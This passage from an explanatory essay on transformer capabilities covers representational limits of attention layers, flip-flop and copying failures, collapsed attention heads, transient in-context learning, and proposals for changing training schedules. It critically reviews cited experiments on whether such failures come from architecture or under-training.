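In a one-layer model, a token's score depends only on that token, the final question mark and their positions. So Alice can compute the weighted average of her tokens' values, and their total weight, without knowing where Bob's question mark is. She sends both to Bob, who adds his tokens and finishes the calculation. Her message takes about m · p bits per head. If the layer always gave the right answer, Bob could recover any of the k bits this way, so h · m · p can't be much smaller than k.

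The argument does not hold for two layers, because the key at f₃ can then also contain e₃. For the same reason, the limit does not apply to the modified heads of Olsson and colleagues, which mix the previous token's key into the current one. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments show a small single layer cannot recognise nested brackets.

The theorem requires a correct answer on every sequence, so a one-layer model could still do well on most natural text. It also doesn't specify c, so it can't be used to calculate the length at which a particular model fails. Large language models have dozens of layers, so this limit can't explain why one of them lacks an induction head.

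*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer can also match longer contexts, finding earlier places where the last k tokens were the same, for any k. In a simpler version with two heads in the first layer, each head summarises k neighbouring tokens as a weighted sum, with weights that triple at each step back. The sum for "A B" is one part B to three parts A, and the sum for "B A" is the reverse, so the sum preserves the order of the tokens. The second layer compares the current context's summary with those of earlier contexts, and the similarity is highest where they are identical.

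Edelman and colleagues found that models with a single head per layer never learned to use the previous two symbols, which seemed to be because they had too few heads. But one head per layer is enough in principle, although the construction that shows this also uses feed-forward blocks, which their models lacked. Adding feed-forward blocks to some of those models and training the others ten times longer could help show whether they failed because they lacked those blocks or because they were trained too briefly.

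### Remembering a single bit

A model can also fail at a task that its architecture can represent. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) used sequences of three instructions, "write", "ignore" and "read", each followed by a bit. The bit after "read" must match the bit after the most recent "write", so "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read" must be followed by 0. A two-layer transformer can represent this rule.

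In the training sequences, 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The transformers seemed perfect on new sequences of the same kind, but made scattered errors when the share was 98% or 10%. The 98% sequences contain long stretches without a "write", which are very rare in training. For a "read" late in the sequence, the chance that none of the previous 100 instructions was a "write" is about 1 in 38,000 when the "ignore" share is 80%, and 37% when it is 98%. In the 10% sequences, the correct "write" is close by, but many older ones compete with it for attention.

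More training sequences of the usual kind, more steps and larger networks all helped a little. Training on a mixture that included rare kinds of sequence helped far more, and 6 of 25 such runs made no errors. The transformers were therefore under-trained only in that they had seen too few examples of certain gaps. This shortage mattered because of the architecture, since an LSTM made no errors in any of 100 runs with a twentieth of the training sequences.

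Liu, Ash and their co-authors suspected that the softmax can spread weight over too many irrelevant tokens, and that a head can attend sharply to the wrong "write". When they penalised diffuse attention during training, errors fell about tenfold, but some heads then attended sharply to the wrong tokens.

Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *TRA*, changed the attention rule to address both. Their heads discard every token with a score of zero or below, count distance only among the tokens that remain, and favour the nearest. A "write" 200 tokens back is at distance one if no later token has matched. The table gives the percentage of sequences that small four-layer models got entirely right, averaged over four runs. The induction and copying models trained on sequences of up to 50 tokens.

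| Test | RoPE | No position information | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop, 98% "ignore" | 72.8 | 99.97 | 100 |
| Flip-flop, 10% "ignore" | 100 | 0.15 | 100 |
| Induction, 50 to 100 tokens | 7.9 | 13.4 | 100 |
| Induction, 200 to 300 tokens | 0 | 0 | 99.3 |
| Copying, 200 to 300 tokens | 0 | 0 | 98.2 |

Without position information, the models handled long gaps but couldn't identify which of several nearby "writes" was the latest. The changed rule combines both kinds of information. Models with roughly 100 million parameters predicted Wikipedia text about as well with this rule as with RoPE, but nobody has shown that it works at the scale of current language models.

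These results don't prove that the RoPE models would never catch up. A fuller test would vary the number of training steps and the share of long gaps separately for each attention rule. If RoPE models need long gaps in their training data and models with the changed rule don't, the training examples a model needs depend on its architecture.

### Copying text that repeats itself

Large language models also fail at exact copying. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on reproducing strings made from two distinct symbols. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, well within the models' context windows. Accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50%. The models also made mistakes when converting 200 to 500 measurements into a list for a Python program.

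The scoring counts a string as wrong if it has even one wrong symbol, so a model that gets 99.97% of symbols right would copy only about 55% of 2,000-symbol strings perfectly. The test ran some models with reasoning turned off or set low, and it did not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Strictness can't explain another result. Wen and colleagues built strings of 1,000 symbols by repeating a short block and then flipping some symbols at random. The three models they tested copied the string worse as more blocks stayed intact.

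Induction heads would produce this kind of error. A model can copy by searching the original for the last few symbols it wrote and adding whatever came next, but in a repetitive string those symbols occur in many places. It could instead copy by position, taking the tenth symbol from the tenth place. This is awkward with ordinary position encoding because the distance from each copied symbol back to its source depends on the length of the string.

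Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer with RoPE can copy every string of up to five symbols drawn from a two-symbol alphabet, while a two-layer one can copy much longer strings if its weights are large enough. They conclude that training leads models away from a solution they could represent. In a small trained model, the heads mixed both methods, and the last layer sometimes attended to wrong symbols near the right one.

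One remedy is to give each token two coordinates, a row and a column, and start a new row at every line break. Half of the entries in each query and key encode the difference in rows, and the other half encode the difference in columns. If the original and the copy are on separate lines, each symbol's source is in the same column or a fixed number of columns away, however long the original is.

The comparison of the two encodings used models with 730 million parameters, pretrained on different amounts of text. Each model was then trained on the same 200,000 copying examples, with strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. One test used the same kind of string, and the other used more repetitive strings. The table shows the percentage of perfect copies.

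| Position encoding | Pretraining tokens | Same kind, 2K | Repetitive, 1K | Repetitive, 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 15 billion | 11.0 | 15.5 | 0.0 |
| RoPE | 100 billion | 29.2 | 24.7 | 1.8 |
| Rows and columns | 15 billion | 74.6 | 92.8 | 10.9 |
| Rows and columns | 100 billion | 96.3 | 100 | 100 |

In every test shown, the model that encoded position by row and column did better after 15 billion tokens of pretraining than the RoPE model did after 100 billion. Extra pretraining helped the RoPE model only a little, but it greatly improved the model whose encoding suited the task. Because the study varied both architecture and amount of training, it gives the clearest comparison of their effects on these failures.

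The comparison varied general pretraining but not training on copying. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also kept failing after training on the same copying examples, but much more of this training might have helped. Small RoPE models trained only on copying became almost perfect on strings of up to 100 symbols, the longest in their training, but failed on longer ones. Ruling out under-training would require training the RoPE models on copying for longer and testing whether they ever copy strings longer than those in their training.

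### Heads stuck on the first token

A head can also settle into a state that further training may not change. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (Schallon, 2026) examined four open BLOOM models with 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters. It classed 31% to 44% of their heads as collapsed, meaning they put more than half of their attention on the first token. Most of these heads were well above half, but in the 1.7-billion-parameter model only three of 384 heads exceeded 95%.

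Schallon gave the collapsed heads in that model new random query, key and value weights and set their output weights to zero so that they would not disturb the rest of the model at first. Schallon then trained only these heads, with everything else frozen, and reports that this "recovers 98.7% operational head capacity".

That figure is the share of all heads that passed the attention test afterwards, 379 of 384, up from 242. It doesn't measure any ability. A head with random weights might also pass, since it has no learned preference for the first token. The model's predictions became worse on 12 varied prompts, where perplexity rose from 21.5 to 28.8. In a second run, with training on ordinary web text, perplexity improved from 32.4 to 29.3 on other web texts but again became worse on the 12 prompts. Any further training on web text could have this effect, with or without a reset.

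Schallon also trained the collapsed heads without resetting them, and none recovered in 15 passes over the training text. This is evidence against the simplest under-training explanation, that the heads only needed more steps. But the test was short by pretraining standards. The web-text corpus, for instance, had only about 541,000 tokens. If the reset heads did learn something useful from so little text, their earlier weights had probably held them back, rather than a shortage of data.

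The heads may not have needed repair. Some could be induction heads that were idle because the prompts contained no match for them. Schallon reports similar results with different prompts, which makes this explanation less likely for most of the heads.

Schallon's explanation of the collapse is also doubtful. BLOOM uses ALiBi, a position encoding that lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance, at a preset rate that differs between heads. The paper attributes the collapse to the steepest penalties, but by its own figures the collapsed heads are concentrated among the later heads in each layer, where the penalties are smallest. At a distance of 100 tokens, the penalty is 70.7 points for the first head and only 0.39 for the last. The later heads may have collapsed onto the first token because their small penalties still allowed them to attend to it from far away.

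A better experiment would start from one checkpoint and train three copies on the same extra text. The first would continue unchanged, the second would have its collapsed heads reset, and the third would have the same number of healthy heads reset. If only the second copy improved on text it had not seen, and the first never caught up, that would mean the collapsed heads were stuck. If the first eventually caught up, that would mean its collapsed heads had needed more training.

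### Abilities that fade

More training can even remove an ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on artificial data where a model could answer either by using the examples in its input, which is called in-context learning, or by relying on what it had memorised in its weights. In-context learning appeared first, then gave way to memorised answers while the training loss kept falling. This happened across a range of model sizes and datasets.

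A model that loses the ability to use its context during training can look under-trained to someone who tests only the finished model. Saving checkpoints and testing each one is an easy way to tell whether an ability was lost or never formed, as long as the test includes questions the model can't answer from memory.

The cause of the loss is less certain. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) cites a later explanation that attributes both the rise and the fall to "strategy coopetition", in which different ways of solving the task both cooperate and compete.

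It is also unclear how often this happens in language models. Memorised answers could completely replace in-context learning in the artificial task, but ordinary text keeps introducing new names and facts that a model can only get from context. In the language models of Olsson and colleagues, context kept helping until the end of training, although Xu found that individual heads can lose their induction pattern. The risk is probably greatest for patterns that memorised facts can eventually replace, and developers who train small models on very large amounts of text would be most likely to see it.

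### Changing how a model trains

The order in which parts of a model are trained can also affect what it learns. *Delayed Attention Training Improves Length Generalization in Transformer--RNN Hybrids* (2025) studied models that combine attention with a recurrent network, which reads a sequence step by step. When attention was trained from the start, the models learned shortcuts that failed on longer sequences. When attention training began later, they learned to track a changing state and could still use attention to recall earlier items. Training longer on the original schedule could well have strengthened the shortcuts.

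In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, which Gwern calls a "speculative proposal", Gwern extends this kind of argument to language models in general. Gwern argues that standard training quickly finds a solution made of memorised facts and statistical shortcuts. This solution predicts text well, so there is little pressure to look for general rules. Gwern proposes training enormous models, perhaps with 100 trillion parameters, on a small and very diverse set of texts, while repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Large steps should throw the model out of one solution, and smaller steps should let it settle into a better one.

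Nobody has trained a language model this way at the proposed scale. The best evidence for the idea comes from grokking, but so does some evidence against it, since Song and Ye's larger models memorised first and found the rule later. Gwern's plan works only if large training steps and other restraints are strong enough to reverse this tendency. The plan also isn't specific to attention, and the essay suggests it might make networks without attention competitive.

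The proposal is also partly about under-training, because Gwern expects such models to perform badly until late in training. Researchers who stopped early would see only a failed run. A single long run with the new method couldn't show whether the method or the longer training caused any improvement.

Gwern suggests a test that could show whether a new training method offers more than longer training with the standard one. Researchers would train small models with each method, using increasing amounts of computation, and compare how fast the error rate falls on only the hardest arithmetic problems, perhaps the top 0.1%, ignoring average performance. Suppose the standard method starts with a 10% error rate that falls as a power law with exponent 0.1, and the new one starts at 40% with exponent 0.3. Both reach 5% after about a thousandfold increase in computation, and from there the new method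 is ahead. If the exponents were equal, any advantage of the new method would be worth only a fixed multiple of computation, and longer training with the standard method could make up for it.
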